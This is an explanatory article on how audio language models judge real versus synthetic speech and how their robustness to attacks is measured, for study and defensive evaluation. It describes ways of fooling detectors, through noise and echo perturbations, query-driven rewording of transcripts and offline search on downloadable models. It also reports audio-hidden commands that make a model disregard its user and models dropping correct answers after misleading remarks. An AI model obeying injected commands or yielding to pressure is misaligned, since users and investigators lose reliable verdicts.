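# Adversarial robustness of audio language models that detect synthetic or manipulated speech

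## Audio language models as judges of real and synthetic speech

An audio language model takes a sound recording and a written question and answers in text. It combines an audio encoder, which turns sound into numbers, with a large language model like those behind chatbots, which uses those numbers and the question to write the answer. The same model can transcribe a meeting, name the instruments in a song or describe a speaker's mood. Since 2025, researchers have also asked such models whether a voice is real, meaning that a person spoke the words, or fake, meaning that a machine produced or altered them. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the model's answer stays correct when someone changes the speech to cause a wrong answer.

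### Ways of making synthetic speech

Text-to-speech systems usually turn writing into audio in three steps, as King (2026) describes in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*. A front end determines what to pronounce, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model then predicts a compact description of the sound, and a waveform generator turns that description into audio. Each step can leave small traces, called artefacts, and according to King the best current detectors rely mainly on low-level artefacts in the waveform.

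Voice cloning generates speech in a particular person's voice. The system computes a numerical summary of the voice from a few recordings, sometimes only seconds long, and can then speak any text in that voice. Voice conversion starts with speech instead of text. The system extracts the words and pitch from a source speaker's recording, combines them with the target's summary and generates new audio (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*). The result therefore keeps the source speaker's words and approximate intonation, although the audio itself is synthetic.

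A forger may also change only a small part of a genuine recording. *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (2026) gives names, amounts and authorisation statements as natural targets, because replacing one phrase changes the meaning while the real speech around it makes it more credible. Software that restores damaged recordings also generates sound, though without any intent to deceive. *What Counts as Real?* (2026) found that restoration leaves its own cues, which are often easier to detect than whether the underlying speech was bona fide (recorded from a person). A two-way label of real or fake fits such cases badly, and the study replaced it with four classes.

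### How well people tell the difference

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 players heard English clips one at a time and called each real or fake. The fakes came from 138 synthesis systems. Over 35,532 judgments, players were right on 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real clips, compared with 50% for guessing. A trained detector running alongside them was right 94.5% of the time.

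The same game in 2021 had 472 players and 13 synthesis systems. Players were 72.9% accurate on fakes and 72.7% on real speech, while the detector used then scored 95.5%. Since then, people's accuracy on fakes has hardly changed, but their accuracy on real speech has dropped by 8.6 points, which Müller and Choong interpret as growing distrust of recordings in general. That is plausible, though the choice of genuine clips may also have contributed, since the 2026 clips came from three collections, one of them gathered from the internet. The game also showed a fake less often once players found it easy, so the figures for fakes probably understate how accurate people would be if all fakes appeared equally often.

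Cloned voices seem even harder to detect. Sun and colleagues cite a listening study in which people matched a clone to the real speaker about 80% of the time but correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

The detector's accuracy fell to 83.7% on generators that build speech piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, and to 84.7% on diffusion systems, which refine noise into speech. All of these results are for clips from public collections, used without further alteration.

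### From waveform to score

A conventional detector is a classifier trained only to score speech as genuine or synthetic. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, set out the standard recipe. The raw waveform, 16,000 numbers for each second of sound, goes into an encoder, which returns a list of features for each short stretch of the recording: h₁, h₂, up to h_T. The detector averages them,

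h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T,

and a final layer of weighted sums turns the average into two numbers, one for "real" and one for "fake". A standard function, the softmax, converts the pair into probabilities that add up to one.

The averaging step helps explain why partly edited recordings are hard to detect. If one second in twenty is synthetic, it contributes only about a twentieth of the average. Some detectors are more selective. The network introduced in *AASIST* (2021) builds one view of the recording across time and another across frequency, and lets each influence the other. According to *SpAArSIST* (2026), a later paper on reducing the computation this network needs, the network then ranks regions by importance, keeps the top few, merges them into one summary and classifies that summary.

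Whoever deploys the detector must still choose a threshold above which a score counts as fake. King stresses that some genuine speech will be labeled fake at any threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech.

### One recording through an audio language model

*ALLM4ADD* (Gu, Yi and colleagues, 2025) recasts detection as question answering. The model receives a recording, such as a four-second voicemail, with the question, "Is this audio fake or real?"

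The voicemail's waveform is a list of 64,000 numbers. The encoder is Whisper, a network that OpenAI trained for speech recognition. It first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy at each frequency over time, and then into a much shorter sequence of feature vectors. An adapter, often a single linear layer, converts each vector to the size that the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model can then process the voicemail like a run of unfamiliar words inside the question.

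Next the language model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could begin its answer. Gu and colleagues pick out two of these scores, f for "Fake" and r for "Real", and discard the rest:

P(fake) = e^f / (e^f + e^r).

If f is 3 and r is 1, the probability of fake is about 0.88. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so an alteration that changes the sign of that difference reverses the verdict, even if the rest of the model's output barely changes. The formula also does not account for refusals. A model whose most likely reply was that it could not tell would still be given a probability of fake, whereas Gu and colleagues counted such replies as failures when they tested free-text answers.

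An audio language model can judge speech without producing words. Ge and colleagues built one version of the audio language model Qwen2-Audio that produced a verdict token and another that replaced the word output with a two-way classifier. They compared the versions by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged. For fake speech mixed with genuine background sound, the rates were nearly the same, at 23.25% with the verdict token and 23.74% with the classifier.

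The verdict token need not come first. In direct mode the model gives only the verdict, "real" or "fake". In reasoning mode it writes an analysis of the recording before its verdict. Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026), in *SARA*, tested five open models in both modes, after training them for the task. Their reasoning mode covers six properties that human listeners mention when they explain such judgments:

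- prosody, meaning tone, pitch and emotion
- disfluency, such as "um" and stuttering
- speed
- speaking style, including accent and articulation
- liveliness, such as breaths and mouth noises
- recording quality

A language model writes text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. When a model in reasoning mode gives its verdict, the scores for "real" and "fake" therefore depend on its own written analysis as well as on the sound. If the analysis wrongly says that breaths are missing, that error could change the verdict.

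### Why anyone wants a detector that writes

Audio language models are attractive as judges mainly because they give written reasons for their verdicts. A court or fraud investigator can listen to a recording to check a claim that the speaker never breathes, whereas a score of 0.88 alone gives them nothing to examine. Nguyen and colleagues cite Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the US rule on expert evidence, and the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act as sources of demand for such explanations. But a readable explanation can be wrong or fail to support the verdict, and the models in their study often misjudged the properties they described.

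Audio language models are also attractive because one model can do several jobs. In *DFALLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a single audio language model to detect fakes, name the system that made them (attribution) and mark which seconds are fake (localisation), using a different question for each job. They compared it with the same encoder fitted with separate conventional outputs.

| Task | Audio language model | Encoder with conventional outputs |
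|---|---|---|
| Detection, accuracy | 98.67% | 98.02% |
| Attribution, accuracy | 86.98% | 92.69% |
| Localisation, overlap with the true fake segments | 74.00% | 53.84% |

Adding the language model greatly improved localisation, barely changed plain detection, and made attribution worse. On these figures, someone who needs only a yes-or-no answer has little reason to add it.

### What a transcription encoder may discard

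Most audio language models use Whisper as their encoder, which is arguably a poor choice for forensics. A good transcriber should produce the same text whether the speaker is hoarse, distant or on a bad line. Training for transcription therefore rewards an encoder for keeping the words and ignoring the rest of the sound, which contains many traces of synthesis. Li and colleagues tested this idea by pairing different encoders with the same small language model. Average accuracy over three test collections was 84.89% with the small version of Whisper and 95.76% with Wav2Vec2-BERT, which learned from speech by filling in masked stretches instead of transcribing.

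Model size complicates the comparison. The largest Whisper reached 90.87% in the same set-up, so a larger model closed part of the gap without any change in the kind of training. El Kheir, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Textual Acoustic Grounding for Generalizable LLM-Based Deepfake Voice Detection*. They retrained each encoder on detection and left the language model unchanged. Large Whisper's accuracy averaged 91.81% over four collections, and a Wav2Vec2 model's averaged 89.75%. Both studies tested the same large Whisper, but they compared it with different Wav2Vec2 models and used different training data, so neither settles which type of encoder works better.

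Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) make a weaker version of the argument in *Towards Explicit Acoustic Evidence Perception in Audio LLMs for Speech Deepfake Detection*. They argue that the acoustic traces survive the encoder but are weakened, so the language model has trouble using them and relies on the meaning of the speech instead. When they gave the model a spectrogram image along with the audio, accuracy rose from 98.76% to 99.46% on one standard dataset but only from 93.04% to 93.05% on a later one. If poor access to the acoustic evidence were the only problem, we would expect a larger gain on the later dataset.

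The encoder also affects which frequencies a detector relies on. Ge and colleagues removed one frequency band at a time from mixtures of speech and background sound. For a conventional detector built on XLS-R, an encoder trained only on speech, removing the lowest band (below 800 hertz) harmed fake speech detection most, raising the equal error rate from 21.21% to 32.53%. For one built on Whisper, removing the highest band (above 7,200 hertz) did the most harm. Two detectors with similar scores on clean recordings may therefore fail under different alterations.

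### Where the input can change

The earliest point of attack is the transcript. A linguistic perturbation changes its wording before a synthesiser turns it into speech, ideally without changing its meaning. The result is a new synthetic recording with no added noise or edits to the sound. The detector might still classify it differently, because different words produce different sounds and rhythms and because the language model also responds to meaning. A test of this kind has to keep constant the synthetic voice, or voice profile, which researchers label by gender and accent.

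A signal-level perturbation changes the sound itself, for example by adding noise or echo, time-stretching it or compressing it. It can be applied to both real and fake speech, so it can make a detector label real speech as fake as well as miss fakes.

Audio language models take instructions, which gives them another vulnerability that conventional detectors lack. *ISA-Bench* (2025) found that even leading models do worse on basic audio tasks when the wording or required format of the instruction changes. Training on the task seems to help a good deal. Gu and colleagues' detector had equal error rates between 1.30% and 1.39% across five phrasings of the question. Operators can also use a fixed question, but they have less control where users type freely. A user may, for example, say that the caller is certainly genuine.

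*Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after a misleading remark from the user, though it did not test fake speech detection. On arithmetic and moral questions, the average rate across three models was 14.05% when the question and remark were both text and 41.51% when both were spoken. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that commands hidden in audio can make a model disregard what its user asked. A recording under examination could therefore contain commands that interfere with the detector's judgment.

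### Accident and search

Speech is often altered with no intent to deceive. Phones compress it, cafés add background noise, and old recordings hiss. Detectors can fail even when nobody is looking for a weakness. King describes research in which some detectors failed on synthesisers included in their training data after nearly trivial changes to the synthesiser, including a different random seed.

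An attacker searches for an alteration that flips a correct verdict. In a black-box attack, the attacker only queries the model and reads its answers, while a white-box attack also uses the model's internal parameters to calculate which change will do the most damage. Even an attacker who makes random alterations is more likely to succeed with more attempts. If each alteration has a 5% chance of flipping a correct verdict, an attacker who can try twenty independent alterations of one recording, and see each verdict, has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding one that works. A detector that is right on 95% of noisy recordings may therefore handle ordinary background noise well and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

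## Preparing the detector and measuring it on unaltered recordings

An attack turns correct verdicts into wrong ones, so a robustness test starts by measuring clean accuracy, the share of unaltered recordings that the detector judges correctly. For an audio language model, clean accuracy depends heavily on preparation. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, Qwen-Audio-Chat judged 10.32% of a standard test set correctly before any training for the task and 99.39% afterwards. The wording of the question, the choice between direct and reasoning mode, the encoder and the training recordings also affect the result. The make-up of the test set matters as well, because it can give a useless detector a high score.

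### What a model that always says "fake" would score

Most studies of audio language models as detectors use ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of real English speech and of fakes from text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. Its evaluation set holds 7,355 real recordings and 63,882 fakes, or 71,237 in all. A model that ignored the sound and always answered "fake" would have an accuracy of

63,882 / 71,237 = 89.7%,

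while one that always answered "real" would score 10.3%.

The F1 score exposes the problem. For real speech, it combines precision (the share of "real" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of real recordings that get the verdict "real"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For fakes, the same formula gives the always-"fake" model an F1 of 94.6%, from a precision of 0.897 and a recall of 1. Its F1 on real speech is zero because it never labels real speech correctly. Balanced accuracy, a simpler check, averages the accuracy on real speech and the accuracy on fakes, so any constant answer gets 50%.

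A bank's phone line presumably receives far more real callers than synthetic ones. A detector that tends to label real speech as fake would therefore make many errors in use, even though this tendency only slightly lowers its score on ASVspoof 2019.

### Asking a model without training it

Zero-shot use means asking a model about recordings without training it for the task. Gu and colleagues tried this with four Qwen models and five wordings of the question. Qwen-Audio-Chat answered "real" for every recording and wording, which explains its score of 10.32%. The chat version of its successor, Qwen2-Audio, averaged 11.10%.

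In 2025, Dutta, Ranjan and colleagues, in *Can Quantized Audio Language Models Perform Zero-Shot Spoofing Detection?*, tested five models in a different way. Instead of reading free text, they took the likelier of two labels, "spoof" or "bona fide", as the verdict. On ASVspoof 2019 they obtained these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Fakes judged correctly | Real speech judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
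| MERaLiON | 89.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| LTU-AS | 86.1% | 95.8% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-Audio | 57.9% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| GAMA | 42.4% | 42.6% | 40.5% |
| SALMONN | 23.7% | 17.9% | 73.7% |

MERaLiON's accuracy is exactly what it would be if the model gave the same answer every time. SALMONN has the lowest accuracy of the five models, but it is the only one that recognised most of the real speech. Dutta and colleagues conclude that all the models are biased towards "spoof". Their figures support this for MERaLiON and LTU-AS on this dataset, but SALMONN tends to call speech real. MERaLiON's bias also reversed on In-the-Wild, a collection of real-world recordings, where it accepted 98.1% of the real speech and caught only 14.6% of the fakes.

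The two studies also got opposite results with Qwen-Audio. Dutta and colleagues found that it classified no real speech as real, while Gu and colleagues found that its chat version classified everything as real. The teams used different label words and different methods to extract the model's answer, and they may have used different versions of the model. Zero-shot bias therefore seems to depend on the whole set-up as well as the model.

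Dutta and colleagues also stored the models' parameters at lower numerical precision, which saves memory. Going from 32 bits to 16 changed little. At 8 bits, LTU-AS's accuracy rose from 86.1% to 89.7%, but this is misleading because the model correctly recognised only 0.1% of real speech, down from 1.7%.

Chuchra, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Viability of Employing Multi-modal Large Language Models*, removed the imbalance by testing on all 7,355 real recordings and an equal number of fakes, so that a constant answer would score 50%. They asked Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN a direct question, a yes-or-no question, and a longer question that described typical signs of synthetic speech, such as a monotonous tone. Qwen2-Audio scored 34%, 36% and 43% respectively, and SALMONN 46%, 50% and 45%. The description helped Qwen2-Audio somewhat, but its score was still below 50%. These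 figures may overstate accuracy, because they exclude answers that weren't in the requested format.

Newer models do better on some fakes. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) tested six open models on up to 1,000 recordings from each of 16 test sets. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 52.1% for Step-Audio-2-mini to 64.7% for Qwen3-Omni. Qwen3-Omni reached 90.2% on one part of ASVspoof 2021 but was close to chance on SpoofCeleb (51.2%) and LibriSeVoc (52.4%). It can evidently pick up traces of some synthesisers without training, but a user could not rely on this when the synthesiser is unknown. Closed commercial models may behave differently.

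### Fine-tuning on labelled recordings

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled examples of the task. Retraining all of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters is expensive, so most teams use low-rank adaptation. They leave each large weight matrix W unchanged and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product they add to it:

W′ = W + AB.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A is 4,096 by 16 and B is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W.

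Gu and colleagues adapted the language model inside Qwen-Audio-Chat in this way, using the 25,380 training recordings of ASVspoof 2019. With the audio encoder frozen, the equal error rate on the evaluation set was 1.30%. When they trained the encoder as well, it fell to 0.41%, compared with 0.83% for AASIST, the best of their conventional detectors. Even with only 20 real recordings and 178 fakes for training, the equal error rate on this dataset stayed below 5%.

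AASIST's accuracy in the same comparison was 95.18%, which seems low given its equal error rate of 0.83%. Accuracy depends on the threshold in use, so a detector can separate the two classes almost perfectly and still misclassify many recordings.

Chuchra and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on 5,160 recordings, half of them real. SALMONN scored between 96% and 98% on the balanced test set. Qwen2-Audio scored 96% on the direct question when trained only on that question, but 59% when trained on a mix of direct and descriptive questions. The same mix slightly helped SALMONN. Wording barely affected Gu and colleagues' trained detector, so one poor training run may explain Qwen2-Audio's lower score.

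### How Nguyen and colleagues prepared five models

The fullest evidence on attacks against these detectors comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who prepared five open models:

- Qwen2-Audio-7B
- Phi-4-multimodal
- gemma-3n-E4B
- granite-speech-3.3-8B
- Audio-Flamingo-3

Each model was fine-tuned on ASVspoof 2019 with a memory-saving form of low-rank adaptation, at rank 16. Training rewarded the model only for reproducing the answer. In reasoning mode, the answer is several paragraphs of analysis followed by a one-word verdict, so most of the training signal came from the wording of the analysis. This may be one reason some models judged less accurately in that mode.

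ASVspoof 2019 contains labels for its recordings but no explanations of those labels, so Nguyen and colleagues had to create them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the first explanations, which covered the six properties from prosody to recording quality. The team then fine-tuned an audio language model on a small seed set, used it to generate more explanations, and repeated both steps. Qwen2-Audio generated the main training set, and Audio-Flamingo-3 generated a second one for comparison.

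The researchers also annotated 100 examples by hand, half for real recordings and half for fakes. Models that started from these did worse than models that started from the 100 machine-written examples. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models may adapt more easily to the consistent structure of machine-written text than to the correctness of human reasoning.

Two of the published training examples use the same features to support opposite verdicts. Fluent speech without filler words is treated as a warning sign in the example for a fake recording, but as typical of a calm speaker in the example for a real one. A lack of liveliness likewise supports "fake" in the first example and "real" in the second. From examples like these, a model could learn to write reasons that suit its verdict without learning which sounds distinguish real speech from fake.

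### Clean results in direct and reasoning mode

Nguyen and colleagues compared the five models with three conventional detectors on ASVspoof 2019. The last row gives the constant answer for comparison.

| Detector | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | F1 on real speech, direct | F1 on real speech, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n | 99.89% | 95.63% | 99.52% | 81.95% |
| granite-speech | 99.87% | 96.11% | 99.39% | 78.39% |
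| Qwen2-Audio | 98.00% | 98.20% | 91.19% | 91.70% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 97.78% | 96.35% | 89.42% | 83.01% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 92.11% | 97.00% | 72.35% | 87.30% |
| AASIST-2 | 99.58% | – | 98.02% | – |
| CLAD | 98.78% | – | 94.37% | – |
| RawNet-2 | 90.86% | – | 68.82% | – |
| Always "fake" | 89.68% | – | 0% | – |

In direct mode, gemma-3n and granite-speech slightly outperformed AASIST-2, the best conventional detector. Reasoning mode lowered the accuracy of gemma-3n, granite-speech and Phi-4-multimodal by an average of 3.15 points, a drop just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069). It barely changed Qwen2-Audio's accuracy and raised Audio-Flamingo-3's by nearly five points.

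The F1 scores for real speech vary far more than the accuracies. In reasoning mode, granite-speech lost under 4 points of accuracy but 21 points of F1. Together, the two measures also reveal which kind of mistake a detector makes. If c is the number of real recordings judged correctly and e is the total number of errors, then

F1 on real speech = 2c / (2c + e).

For granite-speech in reasoning mode, an accuracy of 96.11% means about 2,770 errors on the full evaluation set. An F1 of 78.39% then implies that the model correctly classified about 5,030 real recordings (c). It therefore labeled roughly 2,330 of the 7,355 real recordings, or 32%, as fake, and missed fewer than 1% of the fakes. By the same calculation, Audio-Flamingo-3 in reasoning mode accepted nearly all the real speech but missed about 3.3% of the fakes. The two detectors are less than one point apart in accuracy, but a bank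 using granite-speech would turn away about a third of its genuine callers if they sounded like the speakers in this dataset.

The published F1 scores for fakes agree closely with both calculations. For gemma-3n in reasoning mode, the published scores do not fit the class counts, possibly because some answers lacked a readable verdict. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the declines of gemma-3n and granite-speech mainly to real speech misclassified as fake.

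Reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. Xiao and Dang trained their own audio language model, VeriSpoof, to write checkable statements before its verdict, such as the noise level and which seconds are synthetic. They compared this with an immediate answer from the same model. On recordings that were synthetic throughout and came from familiar datasets, the two methods almost always agreed. On PartialEdit, a set of partly edited recordings, the base version of VeriSpoof was right 99.6% of the time after its analysis and 78.4% of the time without it. According to Xiao and Dang, the immediate answer summarises the whole recording, whereas locating the synthetic part makes the model examine the recording piece by piece. Nguyen and colleagues used different models and training data, so the comparison with their results is loose, but it suggests that the content of the analysis matters more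 than whether the model writes one.

### Moving to other datasets

Nguyen and colleagues then tested their five models on three other collections without further training. Each cell gives accuracy in direct mode, then in reasoning mode.

| Model | ASVspoof 2021 | Fake or Real | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n | 98.0% / 64.2% | 87.3% / 46.6% | 84.5% / 55.4% |
| granite-speech | 96.6% / 94.6% | 53.8% / 51.2% | 52.8% / 43.6% |
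| Qwen2-Audio | 94.8% / 92.7% | 52.7% / 54.3% | 37.2% / 37.2% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 94.7% / 93.5% | 51.2% / 60.2% | 42.9% / 38.3% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 93.2% / 93.8% | 73.5% / 60.3% | 62.3% / 40.0% |

Most models did well on ASVspoof 2021, which comes from the same series as their training data, and badly elsewhere. In-the-Wild holds 19,963 real recordings and 11,816 fakes, so always answering "fake" would score 37.2% and always answering "real" would score 62.8%. Only gemma-3n in direct mode scored above 62.8%. Qwen2-Audio scored 37.2% in both modes, the same score as calling every recording fake.

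Chuchra and colleagues saw the same thing. With the direct question, their Qwen2-Audio's score on In-the-Wild fell from 66% before fine-tuning to 37% after, and they report that the fine-tuned models often labelled most of the collection as fake. SALMONN did best after training on both types of question, but its 66% was only slightly above what always answering "real" would score. Gu and colleagues reached 65.28% with a frozen encoder and 80.28% with a trained one, a difference of 15 points on unfamiliar recordings, compared with only 0.13 points on ASVspoof 2019.

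### Broader training data

Much of the failure on In-the-Wild seems to come from training on a single dataset, though the best evidence concerns conventional detectors. When Gu and colleagues trained AASIST on ASVspoof 2019 alone, its equal error rate was 0.83% on that dataset and 43.02% on In-the-Wild. *Teffic-Audio* (Amphion Team, 2026) trained the same small network on a broad mixture of datasets, with the sound altered in various ways. Its equal error rate fell to 2.23% on In-the-Wild but rose to 16.23% on ASVspoof 2019, apparently because a network this small could not do well on both.

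Teffic-Audio itself is a much larger conventional detector, with 590 million parameters and no language model. The Amphion Team tested it on 14 collections using a pooled equal error rate, which applies one threshold to all of them. They kept the network fixed and changed only the training:

| Training | Pooled equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Merged datasets, random sampling | 7.16% |
| Plus equal numbers of examples from each synthesiser and balanced sources of real speech | 6.46% |
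| Plus additional real speech | 5.44% |
| Plus noise, echo, compression and other alterations | 1.45% |

The alterations brought the largest gain, so preparing the detector for clean tests overlaps with preparing it for attacks. Some of the 14 collections also supplied training recordings, although the test recordings were separate.

Audio language models benefit from broader data too. Li and colleagues trained on ten datasets, and their best model averaged 94.07% on In-the-Wild and samples from synthesisers' demonstration pages, neither of which was in the training data. With the small Whisper encoder in place of Wav2Vec2-BERT, the average was 79.66%. On ASVspoof 2019 the two encoders were much closer, at 99.15% and 95.35%, so a test on familiar data would have hidden most of the difference. Overall accuracy was nearly two points lower with a 7-billion-parameter language model than with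 a half-billion-parameter one.

VeriSpoof shows that an encoder built for speech recognition can also work well. Xiao and Dang changed how their model used and trained such an encoder, one step at a time, and the equal error rate on the ASVspoof 5 dataset fell from 9.56% to 3.10%. The largest improvement came from combining all 25 of the encoder's layers instead of only two. The base version, trained on the official training sets of eight detection datasets and three sets of partly fake recordings, had a pooled equal error rate of 4.43% on the same 14 collections that the Amphion Team used. VeriSpoof-Plus, trained on twelve more datasets, reached 2.14%, which is close to Teffic-Audio's rate. VeriSpoof can also answer questions about a recording's source.

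### Thresholds on unfamiliar real speech

Despite the additional data, VeriSpoof-Plus called 92.9% of real Russian audiobook recordings fake when Xiao and Dang tested it on a wider set of 16 collections with a single threshold. Its scores still separated real from fake Russian speech well, with an equal error rate of at most 1.95%, but the threshold was in the wrong place. An average equal error rate would not have revealed this problem, because it allows each collection its own threshold. The base version misjudged at most 3.1% of the real speech in any language. Xiao and Dang recommend choosing the threshold using real speech from the language or setting where the detector will be used.

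Poor clean performance can also make a detector look robust. If a model labels every recording fake, adding noise to a fake cannot change its answer, so its attack success rate on fakes (the share of initially correct answers that the alteration makes wrong) would be zero. Qwen2-Audio comes close to labelling every recording in In-the-Wild fake, so a test that altered only the fakes in that collection could make it look almost impossible to attack. Reporting clean accuracy separately for real speech and fakes would reveal the problem.

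## Designing the attack test and calculating attack success

The attack success rate against the same detector rises when the attacker gets more attempts or is allowed to change the speech more. An evaluator therefore starts with a threat model, a written description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning systems by similar criteria.

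### What the attacker wants

A fraudster who phones a bank with a cloned voice wants the detector to label fake speech real, while a politician recorded saying something damaging may want it to label the real recording fake. Legal scholars call the politician's advantage the liar's dividend, because convincing fakes make genuine evidence easier to dismiss. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) add in *DeePen* that an attacker could flood reviewers with false alarms until they stop trusting the detector.

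The goal of the test determines which recordings to alter. In *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025) altered only fakes, using a method called TAPAS that rewords a transcript before a synthesiser converts it to speech. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) tried thousands of combinations of everyday alterations on four real and four fake recordings. The 100 combinations that changed the detector's score most all pushed real speech towards "fake". A test that altered only fakes would have missed this weakness. However, *Proteus* covers only four real recordings and one commercial detector, which was tested by its own maker.

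### Access and number of attempts

Black-box access can give attackers very different amounts of information. If the detector returns a probability, the attacker learns whether each change helped, even when the verdict stays the same. TAPAS depends on this feedback. A "real" or "fake" verdict alone gives much less guidance. An audio language model in reasoning mode also returns its analysis, which might show the attacker what to change next.

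The search in TAPAS took 58 to 67 queries per recording on average, depending on the synthesiser, and between 11 and 84 seconds. A bank that blocks a caller after five failed attempts would stop such a search on its own phone line, but not an attacker who first runs the search on a copy of the detector, which is realistic when the detector is an open model anyone can download. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a software library that tests models against attacks, recommends reporting performance as a function of the attacker's effort. For a speech detector, that could mean giving the attack's success rate after 1, 10 and 100 queries.

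Unequal effort can also distort a comparison between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues report average success rates of 47.38% for signal-level perturbations and 61.73% for linguistic ones in their *SARA* tests of five audio language models in reasoning mode. The signal-level attacks drew their settings at random from fixed ranges, whereas the linguistic attack searched for words that would cause errors. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from the search rather than from greater vulnerability to changes in wording.

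### How much the speech may change

An attack is useless if it destroys the message, so *Proteus* checked every altered recording before sending it to the detector. A speech recogniser had to get fewer than 15% of the words wrong compared with the original, and the speaker similarity score had to stay above 0.80. These limits removed 12,558 of 17,405 candidates, or 72%.

Whether a change must also be inaudible depends on the situation. Müller and colleagues argue in *DeePen* that it often need not be, since background music does not make a recording less believable, and noise can support a story about a hidden microphone. For other attacks, a listener's suspicion would matter. Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, judged audibility with two numerical similarity measures instead of listeners, and mostly at mild settings. For pitch, they measured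 a shift of one semitone, although their attacks shifted it by up to twelve. The good similarity scores are therefore weak evidence of how the stronger attacks sounded.

When an attack rewords a transcript, the limit is on how much the meaning can change. TAPAS accepted a new word only if it had the same grammatical role and a language model rated the two sentences as sufficiently similar. Such ratings can miss differences in meaning. In one published example, the rewording changed the organ affected by a scam caller's supposed cancer. The request for money stayed the same, so the change hardly matters to a fraudster, but it would matter in a test that claims to preserve meaning. Nguyen and colleagues did not ask people whether the reworded speech sounded natural, so some of their successful attacks might have made a human listener suspicious.

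### Paired recordings

Each altered recording needs an unaltered recording for comparison. This is the original file for a signal-level perturbation, and the original transcript spoken by the same synthetic voice for a linguistic one. Both files should go through the same conversion and trimming, and an audio language model should get the same question in the same mode for each. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to count answers without a readable verdict, such as refusals, which should not count as correct verdicts or as successful attempts to pass as real.

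Clean accuracy on a standard dataset cannot replace these pairs. In direct mode, granite-speech judged 99.87% of ASVspoof 2019 correctly, but only 0.5% of the unaltered fakes that Nguyen and colleagues made with an American female voice for their linguistic test. Anyone who used 99.87% as the baseline would have blamed the rewording for errors the detector was already making.

### Controls

Some verdicts may change without any attack, because many synthesisers produce slightly different audio each time and a language model may vary its answer if it picks words partly at random. Testers can measure how often each happens by submitting two synthesised versions of the same transcript, and by submitting the same file twice.

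Random changes are another useful control. Before running their search, the TAPAS team replaced one random word with a synonym in each of 1,439 transcripts, which made AASIST-2 misclassify up to 5.7% of the recordings. The full attack succeeded far more often, but it could change several words and try dozens of versions. Because random edits also succeed more often with more attempts, a control with one attempt cannot separate the effect of the search method from the effect of trying many times. A fairer control would make the same number of random edits and queries as the attack.

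### From counts to rates

Suppose that an evaluator tests n recordings. The detector judges k of them correctly before the attack, and the attack flips f of those k verdicts. Then:

clean accuracy = k / n

accuracy under attack = (k − f) / n

attack success rate = f / k

Since f / k = 1 − (k − f) / k, and dividing both parts of the last fraction by n changes nothing,

attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy).

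TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to the open-source library on which TAPAS builds, gives an example with film reviews. A classifier labelled 157 of 200 reviews correctly, so its clean accuracy was 78.5%. The attack skipped the 43 reviews that the classifier had mislabelled and changed its decision on 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The classifier still labelled 29 of the 200 reviews correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5%.

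For AASIST-2 and a British male voice, the TAPAS team report a clean accuracy of 95.1% and an accuracy under attack of 39.9%. The success rate is

1 − (39.9 / 95.1) = 58.0%.

Out of 1,000 fakes, the detector would catch 951 before the attack and 399 afterwards. The attack makes it miss 552 of the 951 fakes it originally caught, or 58%. Accuracy falls by 55.2 percentage points, which is a smaller number because it is calculated over all 1,000 fakes, including the 49 that the detector missed from the start.

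Metrics with similar names can also have different denominators. Holistic AI, a company that makes tools for assessing AI systems, defines "adversarial accuracy" as the share of initially correct verdicts that remain correct under attack. In the film review example, that is 29 out of 157, or 18.5%, whereas accuracy under attack is 14.5%.

The formula fails if an evaluator alters every recording and measures accuracy again, because some wrong verdicts may become right. In *DeePen*, a conventional detector built on Whisper recognised 37% of the fakes in a multilingual collection before any alteration and 99% after echo was added. These figures give a success rate of −168%. With echo, the detector labelled almost every recording fake, including all the real ones, so the higher figure did not mean it had improved. Comparing each recording's verdicts before and after alteration avoids the problem,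 because only changes from right to wrong count as successes.

### A success rate with no denominator

In direct mode, Audio-Flamingo-3 judged none of the unaltered fakes in the American female voice correctly, so the detector fails on them even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues list an attack success rate of 100% for this voice, but the rate is undefined because k, the number of correct verdicts an attack could flip, is zero.

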